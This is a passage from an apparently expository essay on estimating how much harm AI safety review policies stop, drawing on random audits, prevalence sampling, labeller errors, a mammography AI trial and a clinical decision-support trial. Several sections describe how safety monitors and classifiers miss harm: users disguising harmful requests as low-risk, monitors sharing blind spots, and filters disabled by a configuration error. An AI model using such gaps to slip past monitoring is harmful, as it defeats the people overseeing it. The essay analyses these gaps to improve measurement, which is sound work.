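Suppose the company has left something out, and 3% of the unreviewed low-risk requests under the new policy are harmful instead of 1%. Of these 6,400 requests, 192 are then harmful, which brings the workspace's total to 608 harmful requests. Randomisation gives the old policy's workspace the same total. The policies actually stop 25.2% and 41.4% of the harm, and the effect is 16.3 percentage points. But the company's records haven't changed, so its estimate is still 20.6 points.

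Comparing estimated prevalence between the two groups would not expose this error, since both policies' reviews give 4.8% when the truth is 6.1%.

There is some evidence for a weakness related to doing worse than chance among low-risk requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch harmful requests the model would refuse as harmful requests it would answer. The more familiar error is in the opposite direction. If the classifier picks out the worse low-risk requests, and those it leaves are only 0.5% harmful, there are 448 harmful requests and the true effect is 22.1 points.

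### Missing at random or positivity

The missing-at-random assumption becomes credible if the record contains everything the classifier or human reviewer saw, including the full conversation, the account's history and the classifier's score. But the more completely the record explains why requests were or weren't reviewed, the more often it shows that a request had no chance of review.

A fixed threshold is the extreme case. Suppose the company replaces the new policy with one that reviews every high-risk request and no low-risk ones. Reviewers find 400 harmful requests and stop 300. This policy is better in the example because it stops 48 more harmful requests than the new policy, with 1,200 fewer reviews. But the company doesn't know how many of the 8,000 low-risk requests are harmful, so the share of all harm that the policy stops could be anywhere from 3.6%, if all of them are, to 75%,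 if none are.

Neither ignoring the risk rating nor including it solves this. If the analyst ignores it, applying the 20% rate among reviewed requests to all requests gives 2,000 harmful requests, and the policy seems to stop only 15% of harm. If the analyst includes it, no reviewed request is comparable to an unreviewed one. A statistical model will still predict how many low-risk requests are harmful, but only by extrapolating from high-risk ones. Two models could fit the reviewed requests equally well, yet one might predict that 0.1% of low-risk requests are harmful and the other 3%, which would put the share of harm stopped at 74% and 47% respectively.

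TMLE can't correct either prediction, because there are no reviewed low-risk requests against which to check it.

A very small chance of review satisfies positivity but gives unstable estimates. If reviewers see 0.5% of the week's 8,000 low-risk requests, they look at 40, and each counts as 200 in the estimate. The true number of harmful requests is 80, but in about two weeks out of three reviewers will find none, and the estimate will be zero. In the other weeks it will be at least 200.

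Using a language model as the reviewer does not remove the dilemma. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same input, a complete record of its input determines which requests it passes on. If its verdicts vary from run to run, some requests could be either passed on or dismissed, but these are mostly borderline ones. Requests that it dismisses with high confidence would still almost never get a label.

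Positivity can also fail because of a software mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The company could not have learned what they were doing by adjusting its other safety records, because none of this traffic had any chance of review.

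Anthropic could investigate later because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the marked transcripts, but to estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of the unmarked ones.

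### Random audits

A random audit resolves the dilemma because the company sets each request's chance of review. Every unflagged request has a chance above zero, so positivity holds. Missing at random also holds, because the company picks requests at random and harmful ones are no more or less likely to be reviewed.

Suppose the company with the fixed threshold audits 400 of its 8,000 unflagged requests, and 4 are harmful. The best estimate is that 1% of unflagged requests, or 80, are harmful, and that the policy stops 62.5% of all harm. The 95% interval for the rate is about 0.27% to 2.5%, or 22 to 203 harmful requests. The share of harm stopped is therefore between roughly 50% and 71%, compared with 3.6% to 75% before the audit. Ten weeks of similar results would narrow the range to 59–66%.

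Reviewers would find about 4 harmful requests in an audit of 400 unflagged requests, compared with about 80 in 400 flagged ones, so the audit looks wasteful if reviewers are judged by the harm they find. But even an audit that finds no harmful requests is informative, because it limits how many there could be. If none of the 400 were harmful, up to about 0.9% of the unflagged requests, or 73, could still be harmful.

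The classifier's test results can't reliably replace audits, because the share of harmful requests a classifier catches depends on the traffic. An 80% catch rate in testing would turn 400 confirmed harms into an estimate of 500 in all, but that estimate is right only if the rate is the same in deployment. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that score a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when the score crosses a fixed threshold. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, but less than 80% on conversations from people trying to elicit harmful answers.

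Schirmer and colleagues also show how to choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a set limit. The guarantee requires a labelled sample from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will run on. That sample can come from an audit of all traffic, but not from flagged requests.

### Comparing policies without estimating prevalence

The company may not need to know prevalence to decide which policy is better. If both groups of workspaces send the same number of harmful requests per 10,000, that number cancels, as the number of law-abiding people did in Dane County. This leaves

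fall in harms done = stopped under new policy − stopped under old policy

The new policy stops 252 harms per 10,000 requests and the old one stops 153, so harms done fall by 99 per 10,000. With 10,000 requests in each group and no dependence between requests, the 95% interval would run from about 60 to 138. Dependence among requests from the same workspace would widen it.

The reduction in harms done is still 99 if more of the unreviewed requests are harmful than the company thinks. With 608 harmful requests, for example, harms done fall from 455 to 356. The fixed threshold stops 300 harms, so it reduces harms done by 147 relative to the old policy, however many of the 8,000 unreviewed requests are harmful.

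As a share of all harm, the gain is 99 ÷ H, where H is the unknown number of harmful requests. Reviewers under the new policy found 336 harmful requests, so H is at least 336. It is at most 7,136, the total if every request they did not review was harmful. The effect is therefore between 1.4 and 29.5 percentage points. If the error in estimating H is the same for both policies, it can make the effect look too large or too small but can't change its sign.

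The subtraction also depends on an accurate count of harms stopped. If a blocked user gets the answer on a second try, the company should not count that harm as stopped. Harm may also be stopped without a reviewer, for example when the model refuses or a warning makes a user give up. The company can ignore this if it happens equally often under both policies, but if the new policy adds warnings, the difference in reviewers' counts will miss part of the benefit.

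### When a policy deters users

Some policies change how many harmful requests people send. Suppose users learn that the new policy catches more, and half of the harmful attempts of each kind disappear, with harmless requests taking their place:

| Per 10,000 requests | Old policy | New policy, attempts unchanged | New policy, attempts halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 480 | 480 | 240 |
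| Harms found | 204 | 336 | 168 |
| Harms stopped | 153 | 252 | 126 |
| Harms done | 327 | 228 | 114 |
| Share of harm stopped | 31.9% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Deterrence makes the new policy much more useful, even though the number of harms stopped falls from 153 to 126. Harms done fall by 213, but subtracting the two counts of harms stopped would imply a rise of 27. About three-quarters of the fall in harms done comes from users making fewer attempts, and the rest from reviewers stopping a larger share of the remaining attempts.

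The extended version of two-stage TMLE, which lets the policy change the focus population, would correctly estimate the share of harm stopped in each group. The difference would be 20.6 points, the same as without deterrence. That figure is the policy's effect on the share of attempts that get stopped, but it leaves out the policy's largest benefit.

As with PrEP uptake, the share of harmful requests stopped can fall even when the policy succeeds. Suppose the new policy deters 360 of the 400 harmful high-risk requests and none of the 80 harmful low-risk ones. It then stops 36 of the remaining 120, or 30%, compared with 31.9% under the old policy, yet the number of harms done falls from 327 to 84.

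Deterrence is also easy to confuse with evasion. If 200 of the 400 harmful high-risk requests disappear from the flagged traffic under the fixed threshold, the users who sent them may have given up and asked for something harmless, or they may have made the same requests look low-risk. The flagged requests are identical in both cases, with 200 harms found and 150 stopped. But harms done are 130 if the users gave up and 330 if they evaded the classifier, and 330 is slightly worse than under the old policy. A random audit of 400 unflagged requests would find about 4 harmful ones in the first case and about 14 in the second.

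Counts of enforcement actions have the same ambiguity. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of that year, and in July Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. More people may have misused the service, or the company may have detected more of them or become stricter, and some banned users may have opened new accounts and been banned again.

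Appeal outcomes don't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because the users who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans.

If a policy may deter people, the company can estimate harm directly by taking a random sample of all finished conversations in each group, reviewed or not, and checking how many ended in harm. This estimate includes the combined effect of stopping, deterrence and evasion, and doesn't require knowing how many harmful requests people would have sent. It misses harm that users go on to do with another company's model.

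The main drawback is the sample size required. Without deterrence, harms done fall from 3.27% to 2.28% of requests, and the company would need to check about 4,300 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If harm were as rare as 1 request in 1,000, detecting the same improvement would require about 213,000 per group. Clustering by workspace would raise both numbers.

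### Prevalence sampling in practice

The image-sharing platform Pinterest takes random samples of this kind every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company, like Meta, estimates the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given rule. This share correlates only weakly with the number of user-reported violations that the company confirms.

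Pinterest does not give every item the same chance of selection. Its production system sets an item's weight to

views × (risk score + ε)

where the risk score comes from the company's existing safety models and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. Popular and suspicious items enter the sample more often, and ε ensures that even an item with a score of zero has some chance. The analyst then divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk score produced samples with 6 to 11 times the share of violations that sampling by views alone had produced.

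The chat company could do the same in its audit. Suppose 1,000 of its 8,000 unflagged requests are borderline and contain 60 of the 80 harmful ones, while the other 7,000 contain 20. A simple random audit of 400 requests estimates the number of harmful requests with a standard error of about 40. Auditing 200 of each kind reduces this to about 31, but auditing 350 borderline requests and 50 others raises it to about 54, because each of the 50 then represents 140 requests. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Using the original risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the original score.

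This method is especially useful for comparing policies because the company can replace its classifier without changing what the audit measures. The company knows each item's chance of selection, however accurate the risk score is. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate in a simulation, the prevalence estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, though its interval widened by up to 63%.

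Large samples require cheap labels, so Pinterest has a language model label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Repeating this for each of the hundreds of experiments the company runs at once would be too expensive. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method. Pinterest sorts content into bands by risk score and uses the daily labels to estimate how common a category is in each band. It then estimates the category's prevalence in each arm of an experiment from how that arm's views are spread across the bands.

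In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out content with high scores for two categories. The researchers compared the cheap estimates with labels from each arm:

| Prevalence | Control | Filtered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | −0.70 |
| First category, cheap method | 3.81% | 2.78% | −1.03 |
| Second category, labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | −0.31 |
| Second category, cheap method | 1.36% | 0.87% | −0.49 |

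The two methods agree on the sign of the effect, but the cheap method's estimate is about 50% larger in both categories. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods agree in magnitude too. One of the cheap estimates, 0.87%, is below the 95% interval from the labels (0.91% to 1.11%), although the paper says that all of them lie within these intervals. Sampling error could explain these gaps. The cheap method's interval contained the estimate from labels in 92% of about 300 checks.

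The method assumes that content with the same score belongs to the category equally often in every arm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this fails between some topics. For instance, AI-generated images may be more common among art than among home décor with the same score. The assumption could also fail for a new safety policy. If users learn to make harmful requests look harmless, more of the low-scoring requests will be harmful than when the company last labelled a sample, and the evasion will appear in the estimate as an improvement.

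AI developers have also published prevalence estimates, but without comparing policies in randomised groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A company has to choose users, conversations or messages as its focus population before it can say how common harm is.

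*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated ratings of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to study how AI use might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers rated potential for distortion because they usually couldn't see what users went on to believe or do.

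Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for such harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had chosen to submit feedback. They warn that the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed over that period, so the trend has its own selective labels problem. Outside researchers may be able to run more such studies. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions written by partner organisations.

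### Errors in automated labels

When harm is rare, the errors of an automated labeller can matter more than the size of the sample. Let θ (theta) be the true prevalence, r the share of harmful items that the labeller catches, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as harmful. Then

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Dobi and colleagues consider a violation with a true prevalence of 0.1%. If the labeller is wrong about only 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it reports are false. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

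In the chat company's audit, 1% of unflagged requests are harmful. A labeller that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones would report a prevalence of 1.89%, or 151 harmful requests instead of 80. If the company knows both error rates, it can reverse the formula, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

This gives (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 1%, which is right. But the correction is sensitive to f. If the labeller marks 1.5% of harmless requests as harmful but the company believes the figure is 1%, the corrected estimate is 124 harmful requests. To know f to within a quarter of a percentage point, people would have to check the labeller's verdicts on about 6,000 harmless requests, so an automated audit still needs a lot of human review.

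Comparing two policies is easier than measuring either one, provided the labeller makes the same errors under both. The false alarms then largely cancel:

measured difference = (r − f) × true difference

With the same labeller, harms done would appear to fall from 3.91% to 3.03% of requests, when they actually fall from 3.27% to 2.28%. Both measured levels are too high, but the measured fall of 0.88 percentage points is close to the true fall of 0.99.

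Error rates may differ between policies if the policies change the mix of content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one simpler filter had already flagged, it marked 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, against 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A policy that changed how often these groups were mentioned could change measured harm without changing real harm.

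The three models also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two of them scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with the others. Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the safety models flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and web sentences are unlike requests to an assistant. The two annotators agreed on 85% of their judgements, and clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

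The most serious problem for an audit is a labeller that misses the same requests as the classifier. Suppose the labeller makes no false alarms and catches 90% of harmful requests in general, but only 20% of those the classifier missed. It would report 16 harmful requests among the 8,000 unflagged ones instead of 80, and the fixed-threshold policy would seem to stop 72% of all harm instead of 62.5%. The labeller and classifier could easily share misses like this if a company used versions of the same language model for both. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules, and has people check a random subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. For the chat company, that subsample would have to include unflagged requests that the labeller had marked harmless.

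## The MASAI mammography trial, where missed cancers surface later

Some missed harms come to light without an audit. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a mammogram, the scan is recorded as clear, but many overlooked tumours grow until the woman notices a lump and a doctor diagnoses cancer. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used these later diagnoses to compare two policies for reading scans. A random audit would have been harder to arrange because it would have required further tests for women whose scans looked normal.

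Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial's design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and all but 172 took part. After each woman's scan, software randomly assigned it to one of two policies. Under the standard policy, two radiologists read every scan. Under the other, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (7% of the total). Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists made the final decision under both policies.

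Every woman's scan was examined, but the trial recorded whether a woman had breast cancer only if the radiologists recalled her for further tests. The recalled women are the reached cases, and the focus population is women who had breast cancer when they were screened.

The AI policy needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the standard policy's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers under the AI policy and 262 under the standard policy, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women (772 and 765).

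### Two years of follow-up

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. The researchers counted these cancers in both groups, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with standard double reading, published the results. The table adds the raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

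| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening found:

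sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

The standard policy's sensitivity is 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%. Recalls led to the detection of only the 262 cancers. The other 93 were found during follow-up, which covers every woman whether or not a radiologist recalled her, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that outcomes are missing at random.

Follow-up requires assuming instead that the cancers present at screening are the same ones that surface within two years. That is only roughly true. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, some interval cancers grow so fast that they may not have been visible at screening, and others don't show up on mammograms at all. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first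 report on MASAI, cite earlier studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers were highly suspicious on the previous scan. At that rate, a careful reader could have caught 19 to 28 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers, but the formula counts the rest as misses too. For reasons like this, Lange, Zhao and colleagues, in *Test sensitivity in a prospective cancer screening program*, call the ratio "empirical sensitivity" and treat it as a proxy for the true figure.

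### Non-inferior, but not proven better

The trial mainly tested whether halving the reading would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given the saving in work. A trial of this kind shows *non-inferiority* if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin.

The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI policy passed. The estimated difference is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the interval as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

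ecancer's article says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best estimate, but an increase of 18% would also fit the data. The researchers themselves say that the study was not powered to show superiority, as Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences only as descriptions.

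The analyst can compare interval cancers between the randomised groups without knowing the total number of cancers, just as they can compare harms done at the chat company without knowing the total there. Calculating sensitivity requires that total, so sensitivity is open to an error that doesn't affect the interval-cancer rate.

The trial hasn't shown whether the AI policy saves lives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of its three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers doesn't settle the question. Lång and colleagues note that three-dimensional mammography also finds more, but that studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

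### Cancers that count only if someone finds them

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, so by the same subtraction as in the Dane County trial, that group should have had 76 fewer left unfound. But only 11 fewer surfaced during follow-up. Counting cancers found at screening and during follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although the groups should have started with about the same number.

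Chance could explain some of this gap of 65 but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Some of the extra cancers may never have surfaced. Others would probably have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early may have helped the women who had them.

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would not have become evident in the woman's remaining lifetime. *A Bayesian approach for fitting semi-Markov mixture models of cancer latency* (2024) distinguishes overdiagnosed cancers that never progress from those that progress so slowly that the woman dies of something else first. A woman with either kind may have surgery she did not need.

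Overdiagnosis also distorts measured sensitivity. A harmless cancer counts as a success if radiologists find it, but if they miss it, it never surfaces and isn't counted at all. A policy that finds more harmless cancers will therefore have a higher measured sensitivity even if it prevents nothing.

Suppose the 76 extra cancers found under the AI policy had all been harmless, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%, compared with 73.8% under the standard policy. This increase is more than two-thirds of the measured improvement, yet no woman would have been spared a later diagnosis. The rest of the improvement comes from the 11 fewer interval cancers, which could be due to chance. So the difference in sensitivity, although statistically significant (p = 0.031), is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears.

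Follow-up can miss *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. In the trial, radiologists found 68 of them with AI and 45 without. Another 7 interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the standard group were not classed as invasive. If those were all in situ, sensitivity for this type was 91% with AI and 92% without, so the AI policy seems to have made no difference. But if the standard group also had at least 75 in situ cancers, its radiologists found at most 60% of them, and follow-up missed at least 26. Chance may account for part of this, but follow-up can also miss in situ cancers because many cause no symptoms for years, if ever.

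Researchers disagree about how common overdiagnosis is. The 2024 analysis supports an estimate of about 1 in 7 breast cancers found at screening, while Allegretto reports a British estimate of 3.7% in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. At these rates, about 48 or 13 of the 338 cancers in the AI group would be overdiagnosed. Neither estimate comes from screening with AI, which could find a different mix of cancers.

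The types of cancer found in MASAI are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the predominance of small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100. The extra cancers probably include both useful early detections and overdiagnoses, and a pathologist can't tell from a removed tumour whether it would have caused trouble in ten years.

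Sensitivity can also be calculated by comparing interval cancers with the number of cancers that would have appeared without screening. *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of bowel screening, explains that overdiagnosis does not affect this method. In a bowel screening programme in Florence, *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test* found a two-year sensitivity of 71.5% by this method and 80.3% by the usual formula. However, the method requires the cancer rate among similar people who were not screened, and MASAI had no such group.

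Later screening rounds will help only partly. If the AI policy mostly found dangerous cancers early, the standard group's total should catch up as its cancers emerge. But the next round will also find harmless cancers in the standard group, so the totals could converge even if the extra cancers found under the AI policy were mostly harmless.

### The software stayed the same, but the radiologists may not have

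The reports on MASAI name the same version of the AI, Transpara 1.7.0, from the first safety analysis to the final results. Lång and colleagues say that trial procedures did not change, though they don't describe a formal freeze on the software. So the same version was very likely used for every woman in the AI group. If the company had updated it partway through the trial, the result would be an average over two policies, and we couldn't tell which of them had passed.

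Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on 117,709 old scans from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at the time, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 89 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 90 for the older version. Testing the update only on cancers that radiologists had already caught would show a clear improvement, but the update was no better at picking out the ones they had missed.

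Although those totals are nearly equal, 23 interval cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. In MASAI, a second radiologist read mammograms that got the top score, so an update would have changed which women had a second reader.

Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results came out. The researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so they can run newer versions on them. This will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

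The radiologists were part of the policy, and their behaviour may have changed during the trial. The AI policy found 20% more cancers than the standard one among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Subtracting the first report's counts from the final ones suggests that it found about 57% more among the last 26,000 or so women (7.2 against 4.6 per 1,000). Chance could produce a change of this size, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the AI and perhaps come to trust it more.

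The same 16 radiologists also read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. This kept the better readers from ending up in one group. But anything they learned from the AI, or any skill they lost by relying on it, could have affected how they read scans without it. The Dane County trial had the same problem.

### What another AI deployment would need

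A company could copy this design if missed harm surfaces independently of the reviewer, a registry records it, and the company can wait for that to happen.

Independence means that a missed harm must be equally likely to be discovered under either policy. The women in MASAI did not know which policy had applied to their scans, so neither group had reason to watch for symptoms more closely. The registry must cover everyone, and its records must be linkable to the original decisions. In Sweden, the researchers could link screening records to a regional cancer registry, and they allowed six months beyond the two years of follow-up for late entries. The wait for missed harms to appear must also be short enough for the answer to be useful, which would be a problem for a company that replaces its model every few months.

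Card fraud meets these conditions fairly well. If a bank's AI classifier fails to block a fraudulent payment, the customer will often see it on a statement and dispute it within weeks, and the bank can match the dispute to the payment. The bank could randomly assign customers to the old or new classifier and compare the amount of disputed fraud, but it would have to keep everything else the same. If customers with the new classifier also got instant payment alerts, they would notice more fraud, and the new classifier would look worse than it was.

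The bank would also face a version of the overdiagnosis problem. If it counted every blocked payment as fraud, a classifier that blocked more genuine payments would have a higher measured sensitivity. Unlike a radiologist, the bank can ask the customer whether a blocked payment was genuine.

Scams written with a chat assistant do not meet the conditions. A victim may report the loss to the police, but usually can't know whether an AI wrote the messages, let alone which company's. Neither the victim nor the police can connect the loss to a conversation that the classifier let through. Waiting longer would not help the company, because no registry links losses to conversations.

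## The AI Consult trials in Kenyan clinics, where errors are measured apart from alerts

A wrong prescription for a cough may never come to light, because most patients recover anyway, whereas a missed cancer often surfaces within two years. Researchers testing whether an AI tool reduced such prescribing errors at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, therefore had to search for them. In one study, physicians rated the records of randomly chosen visits. In another, research assistants phoned patients to ask what had happened after the visit.

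AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and see most of Penda's patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision, and the model checks the notes again if the clinician changes them.

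### What an alert records

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought it was a cold, but a yellow alert about the baby's fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The model could raise the alert only because the heart rate was in the record.

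Alerts are therefore a selective record of error. The model flags only problems it detects in the clinician's notes, so alerts miss errors that left no sign in the notes and errors that the model failed to detect. Alerts also depend on the thresholds Penda set. Its staff wrote the model's instructions so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, but relaxed the standard for missing details of a patient's history because clinicians were getting too many alerts. Stricter instructions would have produced more alerts for the same care.

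Korom and colleagues compared the final signal in each section of the record with physicians' ratings of the same visits. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the diagnosis ended in red, 35.3% where it ended in yellow and 20.5% where it ended in green. The diagnosis signal was therefore informative, but physicians still found errors in many visits that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the signal was uninformative, with error rates of 29.4% for red, 32.5% for yellow and 30.7% for green.

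### Physicians rate a random sample

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records without knowing about the tool or the study. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. This works like a random audit because a visit's chance of being rated did not depend on its alerts.

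The main results cover visits from 1 March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | about 34.5% | about 29.0% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment errors | about 56.6% | about 49.4% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% (24.3% to 28.8%) | 23.2% (21.2% to 25.3%) | 12.5% (1.2% to 22.5%) |
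| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% (56.9% to 61.8%) | 52.3% (49.9% to 54.7%) | 12.0% (6.3% to 17.3%) |

The approximate rates follow from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which was 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Diagnostic errors fell by about 5.5 percentage points and treatment errors by about 7.2. Allowing for multiple visits per clinician barely changed the intervals.

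The ratings are noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. Random mistakes by the raters would instead shrink the reductions by making the two groups look more alike.

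A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, which the tool encouraged clinicians to expand. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. A rater can't tell whether a clinician never asked about a symptom or asked and didn't write down the answer. This matters most for history-taking errors, which also fell the most, by 31.8%.

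OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Everyone who wrote the paper works for OpenAI, Penda or Nairobi County. The blinding protects the ratings from some of the bias these ties could cause, but the companies still chose what to measure.

### Running the tool silently in the comparison group

In the 2025 study, AI Consult also ran in the comparison group, in what Penda calls "shadow mode". The model checked the notes and logged its signals but did not show those signals to the clinicians.

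Silent running shows which visits would have been flagged under either policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tool gives only red alerts. Until the first alert appears, clinicians in both groups work in the same way, so showing alerts can't affect whether a visit gets one. A visit flagged in the comparison group would also have been flagged with the alerts switched on. This makes the principal strata visible, which was impossible for police stops. Here are some invented numbers:

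| Per 1,000 visits | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 450 | 450 |
| Errors in flagged visits | 200 | 140 |
| Errors in the other 550 visits | 130 | 130 |

Among flagged visits, showing the alerts lowers the error rate from 44% to 31%. Without the hidden alerts, an analyst could compare flagged visits only with unflagged ones in the same group. The alerts might then seem to cause errors, because the error rate would be 31% in flagged visits and 24% in unflagged ones.

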